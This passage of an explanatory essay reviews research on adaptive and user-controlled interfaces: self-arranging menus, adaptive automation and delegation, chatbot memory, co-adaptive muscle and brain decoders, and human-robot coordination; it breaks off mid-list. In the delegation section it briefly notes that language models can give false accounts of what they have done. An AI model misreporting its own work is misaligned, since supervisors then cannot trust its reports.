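Researchers first tested these arguments on menus. Greenberg and Witten (1985) found that people looked up names faster in a telephone directory whose menus gave a shorter route to frequently used entries. But *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989) found that people who began with menus that kept the most-used items at the top were slower than people who began with fixed menus. All 63 participants tried both kinds. The difference in speed disappeared in the second half of the experiment, but 81% preferred the fixed menus.

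Split menus, which put a few frequently used items above a line and leave the rest below it in their usual order, did better. Sears and Shneiderman's *Split Menus* (1994) reports two field studies in which these menus cut selection times by 17% to 58%, depending on the site and menu.

Findlater and McGrenere then compared three kinds of split menu. The static menu's top section held the four items each student would need most, which the researchers knew in advance. The adaptive menu started with the same four but could swap an item after every selection, based on what the student had used recently and often. The adaptable menu's top section started empty, and students could move items there by clicking arrows.

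The 27 students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu. The selections came from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, with the commands renamed so that knowing Word would not help. Students could customise the adaptable menu only during the break between the two passes.

| Menu | First pass | Second pass | Second pass, 22 students who customised properly | Students who liked it best |
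|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 seconds | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | 411 seconds | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | 354 seconds | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

On the second pass, the adaptive menu was significantly slower than the static one. It was also slower than the adaptable one, except among students who had used the adaptable menu first. Four of the five students who didn't customise properly were in that group. They had used a menu with the common items on top for only 20 practice selections, so they may not have realised how customising could help.

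The result is less favourable to user control than it looks. The table leaves out the time students spent customising, which averaged 142 seconds. Adding this to the time for both passes gives a total of 872 seconds for the adaptable menu, compared with 686 for the adaptive one. Some of this gap arose because the adaptable menu started empty to encourage students to customise it. Customising would eventually save time, but only for someone who uses the menus a lot. The preference for adaptable over adaptive menus was also not statistically significant, although the preference for adaptable over static ones was.

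*Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) offers several reasons why these studies disagree. Sears and Shneiderman's menus changed at most once per session, while Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every click. The telephone directory had over a thousand entries, so nobody had memorised a layout that the changes could disrupt. It also matters whether a program moves an item or copies it, because moving an item takes it away from where the user has learned to look.

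To test this last point, they modified Word's toolbars in two ways. One version copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left everything else in place. The other moved buttons out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which shifted the buttons around them. In a test with eight people, only the copying version was significantly faster than ordinary toolbars, even though moving buttons should in theory have saved more clicks. In a separate test, 26 people preferred the copying version. They also tried a version that highlighted useful buttons in magenta, but it mostly distracted people.

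### Accuracy and predictability

A simple rule, such as showing the last eight buttons used, is easy to understand. A machine-learning system may guess better, but users may not know what it will do next. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested whether accuracy or predictability matters more. They gave 23 people an extra toolbar that contained the button they needed either 50% or 70% of the time. The toolbar followed the last-eight rule in half of the trials and changed at random in the other half.

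| Average result | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 197 seconds | 177 seconds | 186 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Used the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| Felt in control (out of 7) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

Higher accuracy made people faster, while predictability had no measurable effect on speed. Both made people feel more in control. People were also faster with a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time than with a predictable one that was right 50% of the time, and they found the random one more useful and less frustrating.

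This supports using machine learning when it improves accuracy by a lot, but it doesn't show that an opaque system is worth having for an extra two or three points. The experiment also had no timed comparison with an ordinary toolbar, so it can't show whether the 50% version helped at all.

### When an adaptation pays for itself

Suppose a correct adaptation saves $s$ seconds, a wrong one costs $c$ seconds, and the system is right with probability $p$. Adapting saves time on average if

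$$ps-(1-p)c>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{s+c}$$

If $s=0.8$ and $c=0.5$, the system saves time only if it is right more than about 38% of the time. At 50% accuracy it saves 0.15 seconds per selection, and at 70% it saves 0.41. *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques* (Tsandilas and schraefel, 2005) found that different techniques have different costs and gains, so no single threshold applies to all adaptive interfaces.

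The formula's biggest omission is the cost of checking. In the toolbar experiment, people had to look across the screen to see whether the button they wanted had appeared. If each look costs $k$ seconds, whatever they find, the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{c+k}{s+c}$$

With $k=0.3$, the threshold rises from 38% to 62%, so a toolbar that is right half the time now wastes time.

Predictability can reduce wasted searching, because a user who understands the rule knows when looking is pointless. Eye tracking gave some evidence of this. People who looked at the extra toolbar first failed to find their button there 41% of the time when the toolbar was random and 34% when it was predictable. The sample was small (22 sets of tasks from 16 people).

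Users can also ignore an adaptation that only copies items, but not a menu that has moved. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) calls the first kind of adaptation elective and the second mandatory. It also points out that accurate adaptive menus made people faster but less aware of the features they weren't using, a drawback that timing a single task would miss. In a follow-up study, people did worse when they had to start a new task.

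The savings can also shrink as people learn where things are. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a menu system that estimates how a change would affect the user now and later, as she learns the layout, and avoids highly disruptive changes. It compared favourably with both a fixed menu and one that simply promoted frequently used items.

Some adaptations need to happen only once. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) describes SUPPLE++, software that tests how well a person can point and click, then generates an interface to suit them. In a study, 11 people with motor impairments worked 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with these interfaces than with the manufacturers' designs. Few people could work out the best size and position for every button by hand, so this is a strong case for automatic adaptation.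 The layout then stays the same, so users can learn it.

### Handing work to automation

A self-arranging menu changes only where a command appears. Other systems shift work between the person and the machine, such as flying an aircraft or watching for faults. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues distinguished four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In *adaptive automation*, the degree changes during use. An emergency, a drop in the operator's performance or a physical sign of overload may trigger the change.

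The argument for letting the system decide is strongest when the user is too busy to adjust the settings. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) argues that detecting a change in an operator does not establish what the change means or whether automation should intervene. A racing heart, for example, could come from overload, excitement or climbing stairs.

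Adaptive systems can also make unusual situations harder. In *Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces* (Lavie and Meyer, 2010), people used an in-car information system while driving a simulator. Full adaptivity helped everyone in routine situations, especially older drivers, but it increased mental workload and worsened performance in unfamiliar ones. Intermediate levels kept drivers more involved and helped them become more proficient, although they could also cause trouble in non-routine situations. An average over mostly routine trips would therefore overstate how well full adaptivity works in unfamiliar situations, when drivers most need help.

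Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), instead recommend adaptable automation, in which the person decides how much to hand over, as a manager does when delegating to a subordinate. They expect this to balance workload better and keep the person more aware of what is happening.

Their method borrows the idea of a *play* from team sports. A play is a short name for a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. In a "Hail Mary" in American football, players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The captain can leave the details to the players or tell four of them exactly where to run (Miller, 2014, *Trust and Delegation*). Giving more detail takes longer but leaves less to chance.

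Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes five kinds of instruction that a delegation system should support. The military examples are based on two of his projects, one for planning unmanned aircraft missions and one for sharing capacity on a battlefield communications network. The travel examples are invented.

| Instruction | Military system | Assistant booking a trip |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Put this airfield out of action | Get me to Lisbon by Friday noon |
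| A plan | Fly an "airfield denial" mission | Book the train, then the flight |
| Things to avoid | Do not fly through this valley | No overnight layovers |
| Things to include | Use this meeting point | Stay near the conference |
| Priorities | Favour the most important messages when the network is busy | Prefer comfort to price, within reason |

In one prototype, an operator can plan a mission for several aircraft with as few as five selections. She starts by choosing "airfield denial", for which the software has a template with an approach, an attack and a return. She must then enter a target, a home base and two other locations. She can specify the formation and the route herself, or press "Finish Plan" and let the software fill in the rest. If the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel, the software reports that it can't produce a workable plan.

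*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005) tested a simple version of this approach in a game of capture the flag. People supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, manual control or both. The results gave the approach some initial support, but the interface included only a small part of what Miller describes.

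Gloria Calhoun's 2022 review also favours adaptable over adaptive automation. She had worked with Miller on play-based control of unmanned vehicles, so she knew the practical problems well but was not a disinterested reviewer.

Giving people a choice doesn't always help them. More information about an automated system's advice generally helps people judge when to accept it. But in an experiment on unmanned vehicles, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that letting operators choose how much of this information they received did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. A good default may therefore help users more than an additional control.

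Delegation also depends on unstated assumptions. For example, a football captain doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Miller calls this shared knowledge a "backplane" and notes that it is hard to give to a machine. In 2014 he also wrote that machines never deliberately misled a supervisor about whether they were following instructions. That assumption is much less safe for language models, which can give false accounts of what they have done, so a supervisor may need to check the work as well as the report.

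### Chatbots that remember

ChatGPT's memory is mostly adaptive, since the chatbot writes nearly all of its notes without being asked. It is also partly adaptable, because users can ask it to remember something, correct what it has stored or turn memory off. They have more control than Microsoft gave users of Office 2000, whose menus hid commands they seldom used.

| Control | Office 2000 menus | ChatGPT's memory in 2026 |
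|---|---|---|
| View what the system has learned | No | Yes, on a summary page |
| Edit it | No | Yes |
| Undo it | Only by resetting everything | By correcting or deleting a note, for future replies |
| Switch it off | Yes | Yes |

Being able to view the notes matters more for a chatbot than for a menu, because a user notices a missing command when she looks for it, but a stored note can influence an answer without appearing in it. Undo is also limited, because deleting a note doesn't reverse the effects of advice she has already followed.

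The break-even formula requires much higher accuracy for memory. If a correct note about a user's home town saves her three seconds of typing, but a wrong one makes her spend 30 seconds reading and asking again, memory saves time only if the note is right more than 91% of the time. An outdated note about an allergy could do harm that no time saved would justify.

The controls don't help users who think that memory ends with the chat, and other users may not bother with them. Even in Findlater and McGrenere's experiment, where students had on-screen instructions and time to follow them, five of the 27 didn't customise their menus properly. A chatbot could make its controls easier to use by showing, next to the answer, the note it used and a button to correct it. The traveller who got suggestions for restaurants in Singapore could then have corrected the note after the first bad reply.

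A system can also learn from corrections that people make anyway. Moghaddam and Alipour's review includes agents that learn a user's preferences from her edits over several sessions. This takes no extra effort from the user, but an edit can be ambiguous. Someone who shortens an email to her boss may want all her emails shorter, or just that one. It would be safer for the system to ask before turning a single edit into a rule.

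### Generated interfaces and assistants that act unasked

Language models can now write a small interface for a single request, and Google added generated layouts to its Gemini app in November 2025. If someone needs a mortgage calculator once, an unfamiliar layout doesn't matter. But if her banking app generated a new payment form every month, she would have the same trouble as the people who used Mitchell and Shneiderman's moving menus, and a mistake could have worse consequences than a few lost seconds.

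SUPPLE, the system on which SUPPLE++ builds, suggests a way to combine generation with user control. A user could move a setting or ask for a slider instead of a list, and the software treated her choice as a constraint whenever it generated the interface again. A modern generator could do the same, redesigning whatever she hasn't touched and leaving the rest alone. (Changes that a company imposes on everyone through a new version raise different problems, as do neural and muscle decoders that adapt from moment to moment.)

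Some assistants also start work without a request. OpenAI's Pulse, which launched in September 2025, prepares a daily briefing based partly on a user's past chats. Users can ignore an unwanted briefing more easily than a moved meeting or a sent message, so designers of assistants that take such actions must decide when the assistant should ask first.

Suppose the assistant is right with probability $p$, a wrong action costs $c$ seconds, and reading a request for approval takes $k$ seconds. If the user catches a fraction $d$ of the wrong actions and never rejects a right one, asking is worthwhile when

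$$k < d\,(1-p)\,c$$

Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time, and the user takes five seconds to approve an action and catches half of the mistakes. If wrongly moving a meeting wastes ten minutes, asking for approval saves an average of 15 seconds, which is more than the five it takes. If wrongly filing a newsletter wastes 20 seconds, asking saves an average of only half a second, so the assistant should file it without asking.

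The answer changes if the user stops reading the requests. If she catches only a tenth of the mistakes, asking about a meeting saves her three seconds but takes five. One remedy is to let her set limits in advance, as programmers do when they let a coding agent run tests freely but require approval before it deletes files. If the assistant files newsletters without asking, she is more likely to read its request to move a meeting.

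## Tuning neural and muscle interfaces that learn while their users learn

The software in a muscle-controlled hand has to infer what the wearer intends from muscle signals while the wearer is still learning which signals to produce. Unlike an AI assistant, it can't ask the wearer to clarify. Because the software and the wearer keep changing as they adapt to each other, these devices are among the clearest cases of co-adaptation.

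Suppose a woman steers a computer cursor with electrodes on her forearm. The same loop runs many times a second:

1. She intends to move the cursor to the right.
2. She tenses her forearm, and the electrodes pick up the electrical activity of the muscles.
3. An algorithm called the *decoder* turns this activity into a command, such as a speed and a direction.
4. The cursor moves.
5. She sees it drifting upwards as well as to the right.
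6. She tenses her muscles a little differently to correct it.

The *encoder* is the mapping from what she intends to the signals her body produces. Engineers can read every number in the decoder, but they can only estimate the encoder. A brain implant works the same way, with neurons in place of muscles, and a robotic arm can replace the cursor.

In the simplest models, both mappings are multiplications. If $x$ describes where the target and cursor are, $u$ is the set of body signals and $v$ is the cursor's velocity, then

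$$u = E\,x, \qquad v = D\,u = D E\,x$$

The cursor's movement depends only on the product $DE$, so a change in her encoder $E$ can make up for a change in the decoder $D$, and we can't tell from the cursor's path alone which of them improved.

### Three ways to divide the learning

| Design | What changes during use | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoder | Only the user | She can build a lasting skill | Practice is slow, and her signals may drift |
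| Decoder that adapts to the user | Mainly the decoder | She may gain control within minutes | It can't help if her signals carry too little information |
| Both learn by design | User and decoder | A quick start and a lasting skill | Each can disrupt the other's learning |

The last two designs differ mostly in what the engineer plans for, because anyone who can see the cursor will adapt to it.

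Engineers have often set up a decoder by recording signals while a person makes or imagines movements without feedback. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, explain that a decoder that fits these recordings well may not work well in use, because people change their signals once they see the cursor respond. In *closed-loop decoder adaptation*, the software refits the decoder during use. This can tailor the decoder to a new user and adjust it for signals that drift within minutes.

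To refit the decoder, the software has to infer what the user was trying to do. This is easy in laboratory tasks, where it can treat every signal as an attempt to reach a target on the screen, but someone browsing the web gives it far fewer clues. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* (2024) used a game in which people "saved" planets by holding a crosshair over them, so the software could infer their intentions from the planet's position.

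The argument for leaving more of the learning to the user is that the skill can last. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews how brains learn to use implants, mostly from animal experiments. If experimenters rotate the decoder, so that a signal for "right" moves the cursor up and to the right, the subject can correct for it in tens to hundreds of attempts, mostly by aiming in a different direction. Learning takes several days if the new decoder requires neurons to fire in unfamiliar combinations. A learned mapping can be recalled later and resists interference from other learning.

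A fixed decoder also needs stable signals, which better electrodes can help provide. In *Multi-day recalibration-free electrophysiology interface based on carbon nanotube thin film dry electrodes* (2026), researchers trained a cursor decoder on less than five minutes of muscle data and reused it for 48 hours without retraining. Participants kept the electrodes on throughout, but someone who takes a prosthesis off at night may put the electrodes back in a slightly different place.

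Many people won't practise for days with a device that works badly. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn put the abandonment rate for upper-limb prostheses at over 40%, and say this is partly because the devices are hard to use. *Training Movement Velocity Significantly Affects the Performance of Myoelectric Control* (2025) puts the rate at up to 50%. Neither figure measures how many people would have kept a prosthesis if it had an adaptive decoder.

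Adaptive decoders don't work for everyone either. Madduri and colleagues cite a study in which 168 novices tried to control an interface that used an adaptive decoder to read brain activity through the scalp (EEG), and 22% of them could not gain efficient control. Those people may have been unable to vary the brain signals it used, in which case refitting the decoder would not have helped.

Users can gain control much faster when the signals are good. In *MyoGestic* (2025), four people with spinal cord injuries and three with amputations could each produce several distinct control signals within ten minutes of hearing the instructions.

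### A toy game with two learners

A simple game with one muscle and one decoder setting shows how two learners can help or hinder each other. The game leaves out noise, fatigue and delay. The user tenses her muscle by an amount $e$, called her gain, and the decoder multiplies $e$ by its own gain $d$. The cursor moves $de$ units, so it reaches a target one unit away when $de = 1$.

Both sides reduce the error, but each also has a penalty for using a large gain. For the user, this stands for the effort of tensing a muscle. For the decoder, it is a number that the engineer chooses. Each side minimises its own cost:

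$$\text{user: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-de)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_u e^2 \qquad\quad \text{decoder: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-de)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_d d^2$$

The game settles when neither side can lower its cost by changing its own gain. Setting the two slopes to zero gives $d(1-de)=\lambda_u e$ and $e(1-de)=\lambda_d d$. Multiplying these equations gives the error that remains, and dividing them shows how the two sides share the work:

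$$1-de=\sqrt{\lambda_u\lambda_d} \qquad\quad \frac{e}{d}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_d}{\lambda_u}}$$

This holds if $\lambda_u\lambda_d$ is below 1. (There is also a mirror-image solution with both gains negative, and a useless one with both at zero.) With the user's penalty at 0.04, the engineer's choice has these effects:

| Decoder's penalty $\lambda_d$ | User's gain $e$ | Decoder's gain $d$ | How far the cursor falls short |
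|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2% |
| 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 8% |

The user tenses her muscle almost twice as hard in the second case, although nothing about her has changed. The engineer has shifted effort from the decoder to her by changing one number. A rehabilitation device might do this deliberately to exercise a weak muscle, but in a prosthesis that someone wears all day, it would be tiring.

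Speed matters as well. Suppose both sides repeatedly adjust their gains in the direction that lowers their own cost, with the user learning at rate $\alpha_u$ and the decoder at rate $\alpha_d$. If the error and penalties are small, each round of adjustments multiplies the error by about

$$1-\left(\alpha_u d^2+\alpha_d e^2\right)$$

The error therefore shrinks only if $\alpha_u d^2+\alpha_d e^2$ is below 2. If the gains are close to 1, a user with a rate of 0.6 and a decoder with a rate of 1.6 would each settle if the other stayed fixed. But their rates add up to 2.2, so each step multiplies the error by −1.2. A cursor that starts 10% short next overshoots by 12%, then falls 14% short, and so on, because each side responds to the full error as if the other were not correcting it.

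Effort and speed also interact, because the formula multiplies the decoder's rate by $e^2$, which is 0.49 in the first row of the table and 1.84 in the second. An engineer who makes the user work harder may therefore also have to slow the decoder down.

### An experiment with 14 people

Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, tested a fuller version of this game. Fourteen people without known motor disorders each wore a patch of 64 electrodes on the forearm and used their muscles to make a cursor follow a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. They did 16 five-minute trials. The decoder began every trial with random settings, so people had little control at first. Some moved the wrist like a joystick, and others clenched their fists, pointed a finger or waved.

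About every 20 seconds (18 in practice), the software calculated which decoder would have worked best on the signals it had just recorded. This best decoder, $D^*$, minimised the tracking error plus a penalty on the size of the decoder's own settings. The software then moved the current decoder part of the way towards it:

$$D_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,D_{\text{old}} + w\,D^*$$

$w$ was 0.25 in the slow condition and 0.75 in the fast one. Madduri also tested two penalties, one ten times the other, and two random starting decoders. Each participant tried all eight combinations twice.

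| What the researchers varied | Effect on tracking | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of updating | Fast updating was worse | Users' estimated encoders changed less with fast updating |
| Penalty on the decoder's settings | No clear difference | Users responded with stronger muscle signals when the penalty was high |
| Starting decoder | No clear difference | Slight differences in the mappings users ended with |

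Fast updating did worse even though it phased out the random starting settings much sooner. After four updates, those settings still made up 0.4% of the fast decoder and 32% of the slow one.

The most likely explanation is that the fast decoder kept changing before people could learn it. If a person corrects an error just before the decoder updates, the update still relies on signals from before her correction. The fast decoder then removes three-quarters of the same error again, so the cursor overshoots by that amount, compared with a quarter for the slow decoder. But Madduri also suggests a simpler explanation, that random fluctuations in muscle activity affected the slow decoder less. If each $D^*$ is an independent, noisy estimate, slow updating reduces the noise as much as averaging seven estimates would, and fast updating only as much as averaging fewer than two. The fast decoder might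 therefore have been worse even for a person who never adapted.

The penalty's effect matched the toy game's prediction in direction but not in size. In the game, a user almost fully makes up for a weaker decoder, but the participants made up for only part of the difference, so their cursors moved more slowly when the penalty was high. When the decoder amplified their signals more, some participants relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some worked as hard as before and moved it faster, and others did a bit of both. An engineer could treat these responses as information about what each person prefers.

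Preparing people beforehand did not necessarily help. In related work that Madduri describes, people first watched a display of their muscle activity, with 64 spikes radiating from a circle, one for each electrode signal. The researchers expected the display to discourage useless movements, but it confused people and they performed worse.

Madduri and her colleagues published the main experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Meta's Reality Labs Research helped fund it (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*). François Bourquin, an AI specialist at the telecommunications company Orange, overgeneralizes from the result when he says, "It's the machine that waits, period." Madduri points out that many high-performing decoders for brain implants adapt quickly, possibly because the people and animals using them had more experience than her beginners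 and learned at a different rate. In the toy game too, a safe speed for the decoder depends on how fast the user is learning.

A designer could measure how fast each user learns and adjust the decoder's learning rate accordingly, but it isn't clear whether the decoder should adapt faster or slower as the user improves. Adapting faster might produce a good decoder sooner, while adapting more slowly would let the user master the current one.

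### Did the users really change?

The claim that people changed less with fast updating depends on estimates of their encoders. For each 20-second stretch, Madduri fitted a linear formula that predicted the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's error in each. She treated a change in the fitted formula as a change in the user.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that this design can't isolate the user's own adaptation. The decoder affects where the cursor goes and therefore the errors that the user sees and responds to. The fitted formula depends on those errors as well as on the user. Waggoner proves that different users can produce identical estimates. In the proof, one user never changes and the other changes in ways that cancel out within each stretch of data, so both appear constant.

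The opposite mistake, seeing a change in the user where there is none, matters more here because Madduri reports changes. A user might tense her muscle by one unit for each centimetre of error, up to a maximum of five units. A straight line fitted to her behaviour would have a slope of 1 if her errors were all below 5 cm, but 0.5 if they were all 10 cm in either direction. If the decoder improved enough to shrink her errors from 10 cm to below 5 cm, she would look twice as responsive, even though she still responded to any given error in the same way.

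This could even produce the main finding. Tracking improved less with the fast decoder, so the errors people saw also changed less. The estimated encoders of users with fixed habits might then change less too. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the published comparison can't rule it out.

There is better evidence that people learned something. Halfway through and at the end of trials, their errors were smaller in the second block of eight trials than in the first. Because the decoder restarted from random settings every time, the improvement most likely came from the users. However, this doesn't show that fast updating made them adapt less.

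Waggoner sees this as a problem with the experiment rather than the theory, and suggests three remedies. Researchers could make small random changes to the decoder and measure how users respond, since the user's behaviour can't have caused those changes. They could fit a model that includes the user's hidden state, with limits on how that state can change. They could also run longer experiments and reset the decoder less often, which would help separate brief reactions from lasting learning. The random changes seem the most useful because they test the user's response directly, though they would have to be small enough not to disrupt the user's control.

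### Could a good fixed decoder do just as well?

If two learners get in each other's way, an engineer might prefer to work out the best decoder in advance and leave it alone. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that under certain assumptions nothing can beat this. Let $L(E,D)$ be the error, including a penalty for signals that a user can't realistically produce, and let $E_T$ and $D_T$ be the encoder and decoder that co-adaptation ends with. Then

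$$\min_{E,\,D} L(E,D) \;\leq\; L(E_T, D_T)$$

The left-hand side is the best result that any encoder-decoder pair can achieve. If the engineer installs the decoder from that pair and the user learns the matching encoder, the user will do at least as well as she would have through co-adaptation. On this view, co-adaptation is just one way to search for a good pair, with the user and the decoder taking turns to improve. A computer could do the search beforehand.

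The argument is sound, but it assumes a lot. The engineer must know what the user is trying to achieve and which signals the user can learn to produce, and must be able to solve the resulting problem. The user must then learn the matching encoder. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could fail if the engineer lacks this knowledge or can't solve the problem, and note that the same gaps in knowledge make an adaptive decoder hard to tune. They also tested the idea on people using a simulated implant. Participants could learn to use fixed decoders chosen this way and performed better with them, as the theory predicted. But the researchers had specified how the simulated neurons behaved, which nobody can do for a real brain.

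De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, reaches the opposite conclusion from simulations. In her model, the interface doesn't know the user's goal. It reads many body signals, responds to only a few combinations of them, and gradually shifts towards the combinations that the user produces most. The user doesn't calculate the best response either. She repeats movements, and repeats them more if they have a visible effect. The reward for a movement $q$ is the share of it that gets through the interface $B$:

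$$r = \frac{\lVert Bq \rVert^2}{\lVert q \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a movement has a component of size 3 that the interface responds to and one of size 4 that it ignores. The reward is $9/25 = 0.36$. The user's learning rate is proportional to the reward, so she learns from this movement at 36% of full speed. If the interface shifts to respond to the whole movement, the reward rises to 1 and she learns almost three times as fast. With a fixed interface, a beginner whose movements have little effect learns little from them.

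De Santis calls her simulations "an empirical proof" that co-adaptation is superior to user adaptation alone. That claim is too strong, because the result depends on how she modelled the user. Her simulations examine how an imperfect learner progresses, so they don't contradict the theorem by Merel and colleagues, which concerns where learning ends if the user learns perfectly. Even in her model, a user who fully matched their movements to a fixed interface would earn the maximum reward.

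In an invented example, the best fixed decoder might let a user hit 95% of targets after 100 hours of practice, while an adaptive one might let them hit 90% after two hours. The fixed decoder eventually performs better, but a user who would give up after ten hours should have the adaptive one.

The best decoder can also change over time. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* (2019) notes that a user's control may improve with skill or decline as an illness worsens, and that the interface has to change in either case. In the simulations in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (2013), co-adaptation worked better when the decoder's updates allowed for changes in the user.

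### Implants that people and animals use for months

Long-term studies of implants suggest that a user can build a stable skill while the decoder is still changing. Madduri and colleagues describe 2014 work by Amy Orsborn and others in which monkeys used brain signals to control a cursor through an adaptive decoder. The monkeys' neural activity settled into stable patterns, and animals with stable patterns tended to perform well and regain control quickly each day. They also kept control when the context changed. How much the decoder adapted influenced how much the brain's encoding changed.

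In 2020, Daniel Silversmith and colleagues reported a similar result in a person with paralysis. Decoder adaptation kept performance consistent over months. Once the participant had a stable way of moving the cursor in two dimensions, they could learn to add a mouse click without their cursor control getting worse.

These studies gave users far longer to learn than Madduri's five-minute trials did. But implant studies involve very few animals or people, and they seldom show whether co-adaptation was necessary. As Merel and colleagues point out, the user and the decoder can both change and still do no better than if only one had changed. Testing this would require comparing co-adaptation with a well-chosen fixed decoder over the same months.

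Monkeys were already learning alongside adaptive decoders in 2002, so co-adaptive implants are older than some news coverage suggests. In *Chinese scientists make brain-computer co-evolution possible for the first time*, Ling reports on a system that its developers call the world's first two-way adaptive brain-computer interface. It runs on a memristor chip, which may well be new.

### Giving the user less to learn

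Another approach is to start with a decoder that already works for most people. In 2025, Meta's researchers described a wristband decoder trained on muscle signals from many people, so that a new user could skip recording her own examples for calibration. The decoder can stay fixed while she practises. Gillam lists Meta's wristband among consumer devices that respond to subtle finger movements.

A shared decoder will suit some people better than others. Someone with an amputation or a tremor may produce signals unlike most of those in the training data, and a good average result could hide the decoder's poor performance for them, as it can with speech recognisers. A sensible design might start everyone on the shared decoder and adapt it slowly for people who still struggle. In the toy game's terms, most users would then begin close to $de = 1$, where neither the user nor the decoder has much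 left to correct.

AI can also help by inferring what the user is trying to do. If a screen shows eight targets and her signals point roughly towards the upper right, an AI "copilot" can work out which one she probably means and help steer the cursor there, so she doesn't have to control every detail of the path. Jonathan Kao and colleagues tested this in *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots* (2025). A participant with paralysis controlled a cursor 3.9 times better with the copilot, according to Springer Nature's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The participant could also use a robotic arm to move coloured blocks to chosen places, which had been impossible without the AI.

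This is a large gain for someone who had little control to begin with, though it comes from one person with paralysis and from tasks with a limited number of sensible goals. At home, the copilot might steer towards a cup when its user wants the spoon beside it, and she would then have to fight the help as well as control the arm. (Robots that share a task with someone face a further problem, since they may have to infer how willing she is to adapt to them.)

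A copilot may also make it harder for her to improve. If it corrects a poor signal, the arm still goes to the right place and she gets no sign that the signal was poor. That may not matter if the copilot is always available. If it isn't, designers should sometimes test her without it, and gradually reduce its help if her own control is improving.

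## Building robots that adapt to people who adapt to them

Someone who wears a prosthetic hand decides what it should do. But when a person and a robot share a job, they may start with different plans, and one of them has to adopt the other's. Software trained only with copies of itself often handles these differences badly.

Researchers often study the problem with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a small kitchen and cook, plate and deliver soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents through *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. These agents did very well with each other, but when paired with a simple model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The pattern was the same with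 real people, but weaker.

An agent trained with copies of itself can settle on a habit that people may not share. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow passage and can get by if both keep left or both keep right. An agent that always keeps left never bumps into its copy, so it never has to watch which way its partner is going. If 70% of people keep right, it will bump into 70% of the people it meets. Carroll and colleagues found that agents designed for people did better because they adapted to how their partner played.

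### Practising with varied partners

The usual remedy is to give the agent more varied partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one such method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, which trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at different stages. The new agent trains with all of them, so its partners include both beginners and experts. Another method, CoMeDi, looks for partners that play badly with one another, which means their habits differ. The 2024 paper goes further by training a model that generates new partners. The model can also learn from recordings of people.

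Newer methods vary the kitchen too. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 layouts for training and tested agents on five new ones, but the partner in those tests was software imitating a human. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combined varied partners with varied kitchens and reported better coordination than earlier methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. Its tests included 73 people, who each played a short game with each of six agents. Those games measure how well an agent works with a stranger, but can't show what happens once the two get used to each other.

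### Estimating how willing a partner is to switch

Varied practice helps an agent fit in with its partner's plan, but that plan may be the worse one. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presents a robot that tries to lead when its partner is willing to follow, and follows when she isn't.

In their example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. HERB can face the door, which gives its forward-facing sensor a clear view of the exit, or face away from it. Facing the door is better, but a newcomer doesn't know this and may prefer that HERB face away. If the two try to rotate the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

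The robot works through these steps:

1. It starts rotating the table towards the better position.
2. It works out from the person's move which plan she is following.
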